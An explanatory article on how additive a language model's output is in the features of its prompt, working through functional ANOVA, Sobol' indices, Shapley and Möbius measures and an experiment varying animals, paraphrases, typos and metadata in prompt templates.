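# How additive language model behaviour is in the features of the prompt, and what that means for interpretability

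## What it means for a model's output to be additive in its prompt

A large language model reads a text, the prompt, and continues it. Small details of the prompt change the continuation, including details irrelevant to the question being asked. The model's output is additive in those details if each one shifts the answer by the same amount regardless of the others. If the effect of one detail depends on another, the output is at most partly additive. How close real models come to additivity matters for interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a model produces a given output.

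*Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) uses a prompt that lists ten animals and then asks whether the model prefers the number 5 or the number 7. The animals are unrelated to the numbers, but swapping some animals for others changes which number the model picks. Suppose that "owl" in the third place makes 7 more likely. If the output is additive, "owl" adds the same amount to the model's preference for 7 whatever the other animals are, and someone who has measured each animal separately can predict the answer to an untested list. If the effect of "owl" depends on the other animals, they have to measure combinations, and 200 possible animals in ten places make about 10²³ lists.

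### Log-odds and the additive model

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each prompt it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. An experimenter who asks a two-way question needs only the two answer tokens. The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other:

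log-odds of 7 = log( P(7) / P(5) ) = logit of 7 − logit of 5

The second equality holds because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels. A log-odds of 0 means that the two answers are equally likely, and each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Probability is an awkward scale for addition because it is bounded between 0 and 1. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. The choice of scale can therefore create or remove interactions.

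A prompt feature is a part of the prompt that an experimenter varies, such as a word, a sentence or a choice between two wordings. The animal prompt has ten, one for each place in the list. (Interpretability researchers also speak of features inside the network. Those are internal features, and a different thing.) The additive model gives every setting of every prompt feature one coefficient:

log-odds ≈ β₀ + β₁(x₁) + β₂(x₂) + … + β₁₀(x₁₀)

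Here x₃ is the animal in the third place, β₃(owl) is the amount "owl" adds to the log-odds when it is in that place, and β₀ is a constant. Such a formula is a surrogate, a simple model that researchers fit to predict a language model's output from its prompt features. It isn't meant to reproduce the steps the language model takes. To fit one, Boix-Adsera and Tessler sampled thousands of random lists, recorded the log-odds for each, and estimated the coefficients by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. The fitted formula uses about 2,000 coefficients to predict the log-odds for any of the 10²³ lists.

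### Four prompts, worked through

A list of two animals can illustrate every quantity involved. The first animal is either a cat or an owl, and the second is either a horse or a trout. The log-odds below are invented.

| List | Log-odds of 7 | Mean plus main effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, horse | 0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| owl, horse | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| cat, trout | 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
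| owl, trout | 2.2 | 2.0 | +0.2 |

The mean of the four log-odds is 1.0. The two lists with an owl average 1.6 and the two with a cat average 0.4, so changing cat to owl raises the log-odds by 1.2 on average. This change, averaged over all settings of the other features, is the main effect of the first animal. As a deviation from the mean, it is +0.6 for owl and −0.6 for cat. The same calculation for the second animal gives +0.4 for trout and −0.4 for horse.

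Adding the mean and the two main effects predicts 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.0 for the owl and the trout, but the model gives 2.2. The remaining 0.2 is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. It arises because owl raises the output by 0.8 next to a horse and by 1.6 next to a trout. If owl raised it by 1.2 in both lists, the last column would be all zeros.

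Calculating from a baseline prompt gives a different number. If the baseline is "cat, horse", with an output of 0.2, changing only the first animal adds 0.8 and changing only the second adds 0.4. The prediction for changing both is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.4, which is 0.8 below the actual output. The model is the same in both calculations, but the baseline method puts the whole discrepancy on one prompt, while averaging spreads it evenly over four.

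*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives a real example of the baseline kind of additivity. It uses two alterations to a prompt, labelled REPEAT and COT (for chain of thought, or reasoning in steps), and tests whether the changes each makes to a model's test score add up to the change from both together. Across 485 models, the correlation between the sum and the combined change ranged from 0.84 on the TruthfulQA benchmark to 0.92 on ARC-Easy. These correlations are high, but they don't establish that the effects add up, because they would be just as high if the combined effect were only half the sum in every model.

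### The general formula

With more than two features the same procedure continues. Average the output over every feature outside a chosen group, then subtract the mean and all the effects of smaller groups within it; what remains is the effect of that group acting jointly. For three features x, y and z the result is

f = mean + f(x) + f(y) + f(z) + f(x,y) + f(y,z) + f(x,z) + f(x,y,z)

where each term on the right is a separate function of the features in its brackets. Statisticians call this the functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, and trace it to work by Wassily Hoeffding in 1948. In general, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, set it out, there is one term f_S for every subset S of the features:

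f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), summed over all subsets S

The order of a term is the number of features in it, so main effects have order one and pairwise interactions have order two. Ten features give 1,024 terms: the mean, 10 main effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples and so on up to a single term of order ten. The terms always add up to f exactly. Arora, Liu and colleagues stress this point in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026), where they apply the three-feature version to a model's internal activations instead of its output. The decomposition itself doesn't assume additivity; that assumption is made only when someone drops the terms of order two and above.

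When the features are independent, each term also has an explicit formula, an alternating sum of averages:

f_S(x_S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · E[ f | x_T ], summed over all subsets T of S

E[ f | x_T ] is the average output with the features in T held fixed, and |S| is the number of features in S. For the owl and the trout, the formula gives 2.2 − 1.6 − 1.4 + 1.0 = 0.2, as before. Prompt features are nearly always categorical (this word or that one). Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) worked out the decomposition for such inputs in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*. If each feature is turned on or off by a separate fair coin flip, their version reduces to the Fourier analysis of Boolean functions, a standard tool in theoretical computer science.

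Independence brings a second benefit. The terms become orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to zero, and their variances therefore add up to the variance of the whole. In the four-prompt example the total variance is 0.56, of which the first animal supplies 0.36, the second 0.16 and the interaction 0.04. The additive share is the fraction that main effects explain:

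additive share = (sum of the variances of the main effects) / (total variance) = 0.52 / 0.56 ≈ 93%

The additive share is also the highest R², or fraction of variance explained, that any additive surrogate can reach. This is because the mean plus the main effects is the closest additive function to f in mean square, as Hoyt and Owen (2023) note in *Mean dimension of radial basis functions*. A surrogate fitted to a limited sample will usually do a little worse on new prompts, so its R² there tends to understate the share.

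Correlated features complicate this decomposition. Fumagalli and colleagues give the example of a function that is a weighted sum of two correlated inputs. Averaging over the values that one input tends to take given the other produces an interaction term in the decomposition, though the function contains no interaction. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Functional ANOVA* that each term remains orthogonal to the terms for smaller groups inside its own group, but no longer to all the others. In ordinary prose, "surgeon" and "hospital" tend to appear together, which is a good reason to fill the slots of a template at random instead of collecting naturally occurring prompts. Even the places in the animal lists are not perfectly independent, since no animal may appear twice, but with 200 animals and ten places the dependence is slight.

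An additive share also depends on the set of prompts used to measure it, because it weights each interaction by how often that interaction occurs in them. For example, an interaction that requires one particular animal in the first position and another in the second would occur in about one random list in 40,000. It would barely lower the share, even if it reversed the answer every time it occurred.

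### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer has a running sum at its centre. For each token the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as a representation of the token alone. Every layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state after the last layer as

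final state = starting vector + Σ (attention update + MLP update), summed over all layers

The logits are a linear function of this final state, apart from a rescaling step. For any one prompt, the log-odds is therefore a sum of contributions, one from each component of the network. The model need not be additive in its prompt, however, because each component computes its update from everything that earlier components wrote, so a single contribution may depend on many words jointly. Only measurement can show whether the output is additive over prompt features.

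The updates come from attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, and both can make words interact. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. It gives each earlier position a weight, and the weights must sum to one, so how much information from "owl" reaches the end of the prompt depends on the other tokens there. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes the results through a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. A common nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, which acts as a threshold. If "owl" and "trout" each supply one unit to a neuron with a threshold of one and a half, the neuron activates only when both words are present.

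Single neurons are hard to interpret, since many of them respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them share. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for pulling them apart. It is a small separate network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, and its training minimises

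‖h − reconstruction‖² + λ · (sum of the sizes of the coefficients)

The second term pushes most coefficients to zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers treat these directions as internal features and label them by looking at the text that activates them. The reconstruction is imperfect. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite an experiment that replaced GPT-4's activations with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also doubt that a sparser description is always more interpretable. Both points matter for weak effects, because the method favours a description with few active parts even when the computation has many.

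A circuit is a small part of the model's computational graph that researchers think is responsible for a given behaviour. The graph's nodes are components or internal features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. However, the example is a selected success. The researchers estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and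 even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

A dense account holds that the behaviour comes from many weak internal contributions and that no small subset of them is enough. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that about a thousandth of the graph was enough to recover a model's most likely next token, but that recovering the full probability distribution took a great many more small contributions. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a "Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis", on which one task has many different circuits that barely overlap. This counts against talk of *the* circuit for a task, but it is not a dense account in the sense above, because each circuit is small and does the task alone. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses "dense" in an unrelated sense, to describe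 a single sparse-autoencoder direction that is active on a large share of tokens, more than 10% or even 50%.

### Order and spread

It is easy to confuse whether features act jointly (order) with how many terms or components carry the effect (spread). Three invented functions show that one does not determine the other. Let each feature x₁, x₂, … be +1 or −1 at random.

- 3x₁ has an additive share of 100%, and one feature does everything.
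- 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₂ + … + 0.3x₁₀₀ also has an additive share of 100%, but the effect is spread over a hundred features, none of which matters much.
- 3x₁x₂ has an additive share of zero, and only two features matter.

All three have the same variance, 9. The first and second have the same additive share. The first and third would have similar counts of features that matter, although one is purely additive and the other is purely an interaction.

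Statisticians who study numerical integration have long distinguished two such measures. *High-Dimensional Quasi-Monte Carlo via Combinatorial Discrepancy* (2025) calls both "effective dimension". In the "superposition sense" (unrelated to superposition in neural networks), it is the highest order of interaction needed to cover 99% of the variance. In the "truncation sense", it is the number of features, counted from the first, needed to cover 99%. The hundred-feature sum has an effective dimension of 1 in the superposition sense and 99 in the truncation sense. For prompts, Boix-Adsera and Tessler measure spread more directly. They compute (Σgᵢ)² / Σgᵢ², where gᵢ is the contribution of each slot to the gap between two opposed prompts. The result is 10 if ten slots contribute equally and falls towards 1 if a single slot dominates.

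Circuit and dense accounts differ on how widely a computation is spread inside the model, but neither implies anything about the order of interaction between prompt features. The Dallas circuit is small, yet it computes an interaction, because "Austin" depends on "capital" and "Dallas" together. Spread over the prompt also doesn't have to match spread over the network. Ten animals in a prompt might each shift the log-odds slightly and separately through one attention head, or a single animal might act through thousands of components.

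## How interaction is measured, and what changes the answer

The additive share is a single number for a whole set of prompts, so it doesn't show which features interact or how strongly. Other tools measure this, and most of them are older than language models. They follow different conventions and can give quite different results for the same function. The results also depend on choices the experimenter makes before calculating anything, such as how often each feature appears, which output to record and what to replace a removed word with.

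### Shares of variance

A Sobol' index is the variance of one functional ANOVA term divided by the total variance. For independent features, Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, give the first two orders as

Sᵢ = Var( E[ f | xᵢ ] ) / Var(f)

Sᵢⱼ = Var( E[ f | xᵢ, xⱼ ] ) / Var(f) − Sᵢ − Sⱼ

In the four-prompt example with the cat, owl, horse and trout, the indices are 64% for the first animal, 29% for the second and 7% for the pair. The first-order indices always add up to the additive share. A feature's total index also includes every interaction involving that feature, so the first animal's is 64 + 7 = 71%. The gap between a feature's first-order and total indices is the part of its influence that depends on the other features.

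A method called pick-freeze estimates these indices from pairs of prompts. To get the index of the third animal in a list of ten, an experimenter keeps that animal, redraws the other nine and records the output for both lists. The two outputs would be equal if only the third animal mattered, and uncorrelated if it had no effect. The index is the covariance of the two outputs divided by the variance of the output, as *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025) sets out. Keeping two animals instead of one gives Sᵢ + Sⱼ + Sᵢⱼ, and subtracting the two individual indices leaves the interaction, Sᵢⱼ.

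According to Iooss and Lemaître, estimating one index with an uncertainty of 10% takes around 10,000 model calls, and d features have 2ᵈ − 1 indices. They advise against estimating indices beyond order two. With many features, practitioners usually estimate only the first-order and total indices.

The H-statistic asks a narrower question, whether two particular features interact. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from the average output Fⱼₖ with features j and k held fixed, shifted so that its mean is zero, and compare it with the corresponding averages for each feature alone:

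H²ⱼₖ = Σ (Fⱼₖ − Fⱼ − Fₖ)² / Σ Fⱼₖ²

The sums run over N data points and each average is also over N points, so calculating H² directly takes on the order of N² model calls. H² is 0 if the pair does not interact and 1 if its joint effect is entirely interaction.

H² is easy to misread because its denominator is the variance of the pair's own joint effect. Take the function 3x₁ + 0.1x₂x₃, where each x is +1 or −1 at random. H² for x₂ and x₃ is 1, its maximum, while their Sobol' index is about 0.1%. Friedman and Popescu warn of this and suggest dividing by the variance of the whole function when the aim is to find influential interactions. They also warn that H² is rarely zero in a finite sample, because random fluctuations look like interactions. They therefore fit a purely additive model, shuffle its errors to create artificial data sets without interactions, and measure how large H² gets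 on those. In a simulated test with 100 variables, of which eight mattered, this procedure correctly identified one three-way and one two-way interaction and no others.

Another approach is to fit a surrogate model with explicit interaction terms and read them off. These terms aren't unique, because adding 1 to a row of the interaction table and subtracting 1 from the matching main effect leaves every prediction unchanged. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) draw four models of the same function. One seems to contain an AND, another an OR and another an XOR (exclusive or, true when exactly one of the two inputs is). Their solution is to subtract the mean of every row and column of the interaction table, move it into the main effects, and repeat until all the means are zero. The result is the functional ANOVA.

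In *ORACLE*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) apply similar centring to tables fitted to a neural network's outputs. They found that it works best when the inputs have a factorial structure, as engineering design variables do, and less well on text. Randomly filled templates have a factorial structure. A single index gives only the size of an interaction. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to classify its form as well, for example whether it is a product of one function of each feature.

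### Features that are on or off

Many prompt experiments give each feature just two settings, such as a word that is present or masked. Coding the settings as +1 and −1 allows an exact formula, the Walsh–Fourier expansion:

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) · (product of xᵢ for i in S), summed over all subsets S

The coefficient f̂(S) is the average, over all 2ⁿ prompts, of the output times the product of the features in S. If both settings are equally likely, this is the functional ANOVA, and f̂(S)² is the variance attributed to S. With owl and trout coded as +1, the four-prompt example becomes 1.0 + 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.2x₁x₂. Calculating every coefficient exactly takes 2ⁿ model calls, which is 1,024 for ten features and about a million for twenty.

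The Möbius transform measures from a baseline instead of an average. Let v(T) be the output when the features in T are present and all others are absent. Then

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

The coefficient for a feature set S measures the joint effect of its features beyond the effects of all their smaller subsets. Computing it takes 2^|S| model calls. If "cat, horse" is the baseline, and z₁ is 1 for owl, z₂ is 1 for trout, and each is 0 otherwise, the same four outputs are given by 0.2 + 0.8z₁ + 0.4z₂ + 0.8z₁z₂. The last coefficient, 0.8, is the amount by which the baseline prediction fell short earlier.

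Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. For prompts, they divide the difference between the full prompt and the baseline among the features, splitting every Möbius coefficient equally among its members:

φᵢ = Σ m(S) / |S|, summed over all subsets S that contain i

The owl therefore gets 0.8 + 0.8/2 = 1.2. This is the only division that meets four conditions: the credits add up to the whole difference, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes the output gets none, and a feature's credit for the sum of two functions is the sum of its credits for each. An exact calculation again takes 2ⁿ calls.

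| Coefficients for "owl, trout" | Constant | Owl | Trout | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walsh–Fourier | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Möbius, from "cat, horse" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Shapley, from "cat, horse" | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | none |

Every row adds up to 2.2, the model's output for that list. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tabulates exact conversions from Fourier coefficients to the other measures, so no information is lost by choosing one over another as long as all the coefficients are known. Shapley values for single features do lose information about interactions. Two features each get 0.5 if the function is 1 only when both are present, and they get the same values if the function adds 0.5 for each. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score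 single words give positive credit to both "never" and "fails", but those scores don't show that the two words work as a pair.

Shapley interactions fix this by giving credit to groups of features up to some chosen size. The versions that *SHAP-IQ* (2023) defines differ mainly in how they treat interactions above that size. The Shapley–Taylor index keeps the Möbius coefficients of the smaller groups and divides each larger interaction equally among the groups of the maximum size inside it. *Faith-Shap* (2022) uses a weighted least-squares fit to choose the credits whose sums best approximate the output over all subsets. With a maximum size of one, it reproduces the ordinary Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues applied Shapley interactions to a sentiment model reading "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". Adding only "but" to the baseline lowered the score, yet its Shapley value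 was positive because it had strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable". Methods that list every group need much more computation as the number of features n grows, because the number of groups of up to k features grows roughly as nᵏ. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 features.

Measurement noise affects Möbius coefficients more than Fourier coefficients. A Möbius coefficient of order five is calculated by adding and subtracting 32 outputs, so if the outputs have independent errors of equal size, the coefficient's error is √32, or nearly six, times as large. A Fourier coefficient is an average over many prompts, and its error shrinks as their number grows. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) showed that a function with few non-zero Möbius coefficients can in theory be recovered from a modest number of samples. Kang and colleagues later reported that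 the recovery algorithm failed in practice because of this amplification of noise, and they switched to the Fourier basis.

### AND and XOR

Suppose that a model's output is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. This is an AND gate, about as clear a case of joint action as there is. If each feature is present independently with probability p, the output splits into

z₁z₂ = p² + p(z₁ − p) + p(z₂ − p) + (z₁ − p)(z₂ − p)

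The second and third terms are the main effects, each with variance p³(1 − p). The last term is the interaction, with variance p²(1 − p)². Dividing the variance of the main effects by the total gives

additive share of AND = 2p / (1 + p)

Suppose the output is the product of two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Main effects account for 67% of the output's variance at p = 0.5 and 95% at p = 0.9. They arise because a feature's presence raises the output on average, even though it has no effect when the other feature is absent. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states that a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if they are uncorrelated and both have mean zero. These features have mean p, so their product also contains main effects.

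An OR gate is 1 minus an AND of absences, so replacing p with 1 − p in the AND formula gives its share. For XOR, the same calculation gives a share of (1 − 2p)² / (1 − 2p(1 − p)).

| Probability that each feature is present | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 95% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 18% | 78% |

At p = 0.9, both features are missing in only 1% of prompts. In the other 99%, AND equals 1 minus the number of missing features, which is additive. XOR is also additive in those prompts, where it equals the number of missing features. At p = 0.5, XOR has no main effects because an output of 1 is equally likely whether or not a given feature is present, so the additive share is zero.

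The Möbius basis gives nearly the opposite result. In that basis, AND is a pure interaction with a coefficient of 1 and no separate effects, whatever p is. XOR is z₁ + z₂ − 2z₁z₂, so it has two separate effects as well as an interaction. In the Fourier basis at p = 0.5, XOR is the pure interaction and AND is a mixture. Lengerich and colleagues show that in this case the interaction in both AND and OR is a centred XOR with a weight of 0.25, differing only in sign.

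A high additive R² therefore does not rule out a gate. If an experiment removes a tenth of the words at random, a perfect AND of two words has an additive share of 95%. An AND of three words has a share of 90%, compared with 43% if the experiment removes half the words. Butler and colleagues draw their masks uniformly, so each word is present half the time, which makes a gate much easier to detect. Varying p, the probability that each word is present, is better still. *A Fourier View of REINFORCE* (2018) notes that changing the input distribution changes the Fourier expansion of the same function. This can be used as a test, because an additive function has a share of 100% at every p, while the share for an AND of two words falls from 95% to 18% as p goes from 0.9 to 0.1.

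### The scale of the output

An interaction can also come from the units in which an experimenter records the output. Suppose that two features each add 2 to the log-odds of an answer, starting from −4:

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| first only | −2 | 0.119 |
| second only | −2 | 0.119 |
| both | 0 | 0.500 |

The log-odds of −4, −2, −2 and 0 are exactly additive. In probabilities, each feature alone adds about 0.10, but the two together add 0.48, so the interaction measured from the baseline is 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28. If all four prompts are equally likely, additive effects account for 100% of the variance in log-odds and 86% of the variance in probability. Probabilities can also be additive when log-odds are not. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 have no interaction, but the corresponding log-odds of −2.20, −0.85,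 −0.85 and 0 have an interaction of −0.50.

Recording only the model's preferred answer has a more drastic effect. If the log-odds are −3 with neither feature, −1 with either one alone and 1 with both, they are again exactly additive. But the preferred answer changes only when both features are present, so the choice that a user sees is an AND gate. Someone who studied the choices would correctly report a gate, and someone who studied the same model's log-odds would correctly report none.

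Longer answers have no single pair of tokens to compare. Butler and colleagues instead use the perplexity of the model's original answer, which measures how unexpected that answer becomes when parts of the prompt are masked. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, so effects that add in log-probability multiply in perplexity and appear as interactions. Additive shares from studies that use different outputs are therefore not directly comparable.

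Log-odds are unbounded and close to what the network computes, but they are not the right scale for every purpose. A regulator who wants to know how often a model gives a harmful answer needs probabilities.

### What replaces a removed feature, and how large a feature is

To measure a word's effect, an experimenter has to compare the prompt with a version that lacks the word. In "Her acting never fails to impress", deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing it with "rarely" hardly changes the meaning, and replacing it with a mask token leaves a gap that the model may fill in. Each choice gives "never" a different effect and a different interaction with "fails", even though the model and the original sentence stay the same.

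Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three general rules:

- Baseline replacement puts in one fixed value, such as a mask token. It needs a single model call per subset, but everything depends on that value.
- Marginal replacement averages over values drawn without regard to the features that remain. It can create combinations that almost never occur, on which the model's behaviour may be unusual.
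- Conditional replacement draws values that fit the remaining features. The inputs stay realistic, but effects leak between correlated features.

The leak can be large. In one of their simulations, a function used three of four variables, and the fourth was noise. When the correlation between the variables was 0.9, conditional replacement gave the noise variable as large an individual effect as the other three. The correlation did not affect baseline replacement. When a template's slots are filled independently, marginal and conditional replacement give the same result.

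The additive share also depends on the size of the features. Kang and colleagues use words as features for film reviews, sentences for one question-answering task and whole documents for another. If the features are sentences, "never fails" lies inside a single feature, and the interaction between the two words becomes part of that sentence's main effect. In general, the main effect of a block of words contains every functional ANOVA term whose words all lie within the block, so behaviour can be additive in sentences however much the words within each sentence interact. Regrouping words into sentences can therefore raise the additive share but not lower it, provided that the set of prompts stays the same. In practice the set usually changes, because masking a whole sentence removes all its words at once, and the share may then go either way.

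The same applies to Boix-Adsera and Tessler's paraphrase templates, in which each slot holds a complete sentence in one of ten wordings. An additive fit there means that the wording of one sentence has about the same effect however the others are worded. It doesn't show how the words within a sentence combine.

### Weak perturbations

Any smooth function looks additive if its inputs change little enough. Let ε be the size of the changes and d₁, d₂, … their directions. A Taylor expansion gives

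f(x + εd) ≈ f(x) + ε Σ gᵢdᵢ + (ε²/2) Σ hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ

where the gᵢ are first derivatives and the hᵢⱼ second derivatives. Main effects are proportional to ε and pairwise interactions to ε². The interactions' share of the variance is therefore roughly proportional to ε² when ε is small, and halving the perturbation cuts that share to about a quarter.

For example, take the function exp(ε(x₁ + x₂)), with x₁ and x₂ equal to +1 or −1 at random. Its additive share is 99.5% at ε = 0.1, so in a test with small ε it would be indistinguishable from a sum. The share falls to 78% at ε = 1 and approaches 67%, the value for an AND gate, as ε grows, because the output when both inputs are +1 becomes much larger than the other three.

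Iooss and Lemaître make the same distinction between local sensitivity analysis, which uses small changes around one point, and global analysis, which covers the whole range of the inputs. Wording can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, but some changes, such as swapping one irrelevant animal for another, probably move a network's activations only slightly. A good additive fit on random lists of animals is then partly what we would expect from any smooth network, and is weak evidence about how the network treats instructions or facts.

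Extrapolation is a harder test of additivity. Suppose each of ten slots shifts the log-odds up or down by g. In random lists the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √10 ≈ 3.2 times g. If all ten shifts point the same way, the total is 10g. If interactions matter when the total shift is this large, the additive prediction should fail. To test this, Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted the coefficients βᵢ on random prompts, then sampled new ones with each fragment's probability weighted by exp(τβᵢ), so that a larger τ gives more strongly aligned prompts. The measured log-odds often followed the additive prediction far outside the range of the random prompts. This is better evidence for additivity than the fit itself, although it covers only the directions in which the coefficients point. The predictions were generally worse when lists could repeat an animal, which never happened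 in the lists used for fitting.

### Fitted surrogates and full enumeration

Most studies estimate additivity by fitting a surrogate on some prompts and testing it on others. The usual score, which Iooss and Lemaître call Q² and most machine-learning papers call held-out R², is

R² = 1 − Σ (actual − predicted)² / Σ (actual − mean)²

over the test prompts. The unexplained remainder combines interaction with the estimation error that comes from fitting to a limited sample. If the experimenter estimates the output from sampled answers instead of reading it from the logits, sampling noise adds to it.

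In ordinary least squares with k coefficients and N prompts, estimation error inflates the unexplained variance by a factor of roughly N/(N − k). Boix-Adsera and Tessler used 12,000 prompts per setting. Their animal template has about 2,000 coefficients, so the factor is 1.2, and an interaction share of 20% would appear as 24% unexplained variance. Their paraphrase template has 200 coefficients, so the factor is below 1.02. They used ridge regression, which changes these figures somewhat. The median held-out R² over all their models and settings was about 0.75. Since they read the log-odds directly from the logits, most of the unexplained variance in the templates with few coefficients must be real interaction.

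Running every possible prompt avoids estimation error, because no surrogate has to be fitted. In a separate experiment, Boix-Adsera and Tessler allowed just two animals in each of ten slots, ran all 1,024 possible lists and calculated every Walsh–Fourier coefficient. They repeated this with 16 different draws of animals. For Qwen2.5-7B, main effects carried 87.3% of the variance on average, and main effects and pairs together carried 96.8%. The shares are exact for the animals drawn, so the only uncertainty is whether other animals would give similar figures. The difference between 87.3% and the median of 0.75 doesn't measure estimation error, because the median covers other models, other templates and slots with many more options.

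Each added slot doubles the number of prompts. The longest lists enumerated in full had 14 animals, which required 16,384 prompts per draw, and 30 slots would require about a billion. Prompts of realistic length have too many combinations to enumerate, so researchers have to go back to sampling them.

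## Irrelevant details in a fixed prompt template

The animal lists come from a larger experiment that Boix-Adsera and Tessler published in August 2026. They tested four kinds of irrelevant detail on 16 language models and measured how much of the variation in the answers they could predict by adding up separate effects.

### The design

Every prompt is a template with slots, followed by a question. The animal template has ten slots. The paraphrase template is a 20-sentence story about a morning walk, with each sentence in one of ten wordings. The typo template uses the same story, but each sentence either is clean or has one small error, such as a misspelling, a lower-case first letter or a missing full stop. The metadata template imitates the technical information software attaches to a request, with 12 fields such as region, priority and number of retries.

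| Detail | Slots | Options per slot | Coefficients | Possible prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | about 10²³ |
| Paraphrases | 20 | 10 | 200 | 10²⁰ |
| Typos | 20 | 6 | 120 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Metadata | 12 | 6 | 72 | about 2 × 10⁹ |

One of three questions follows: whether the model prefers 5 or 7, whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater harms, and whether the model is conscious. Each question has two permitted answers. The models have open weights and come from families including Qwen, Llama, Gemma, OLMo and Phi. They answer without reasoning first.

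Boix-Adsera and Tessler fitted a separate ridge regression, on 12,000 random prompts, for each of the 192 combinations of model, detail and question, so each coefficient applies to only one model, one slot and one question. For example, "owl" in the third place might make a model more likely to choose 7 over 5 but have no effect on its answer to the moral question. If the question were also treated as a prompt feature, this difference would count as an interaction between the question and the animal. Fitting each question separately leaves all such interactions out of the measurement.

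### How well the sum predicts

The median held-out R² was about 0.75, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.54 to 0.93. At an R² of 0.75, the typical prediction error is half the standard deviation of the log-odds. It is about two-thirds at 0.54 and about a quarter at 0.93. A sum of separate effects therefore approximates the log-odds well in most combinations, but clearly leaves some variation unexplained in nearly all of them.

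The fit was worse on average for typos and better for metadata. Estimation error can't explain the worse fit for typos, because 12,000 prompts are plenty for estimating 120 coefficients. Perhaps typos affect the output by indicating that a text is careless, so the tenth typo adds less than the first. Rounding may also contribute. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format for running language models, a logit near 20 can only change in steps of 0.125. This matters most where the details barely change the log-odds.

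In the extrapolation test, most of the details in a prompt shift the log-odds in the same direction. Averaged over the combinations, the most extreme prompts in the two directions differed by about ten standard deviations of the random log-odds, whereas 12,000 draws from a normal distribution span about eight. The formula was therefore predicting outside the range of the prompts used to fit it, although on average the tested range was not many times wider. Weak details that all favour the same answer can change the model's response. Rewording a short version of the story raised Qwen3-8B's probability of "yes" on the moral question from 6% to over 99.9%.

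Whether an answer changes also depends on the model's starting log-odds. An increase from −10 to −2 is large, but it raises the probability of "yes" only from almost zero to 12%.

### How many slots contribute

Boix-Adsera and Tessler measure spread by the effective number of contributing slots, (Σgᵢ)² / Σgᵢ². It was 9.3 out of 10 for one pair of opposed animal lists, 17.6 out of 20 for an example with paraphrases, and 16.9 out of 20 for one with typos. For an example with metadata, it was only 4.0 out of 12.

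If n slots have contributions whose standard deviation is c times their mean, the effective number is

n / (1 + c²)

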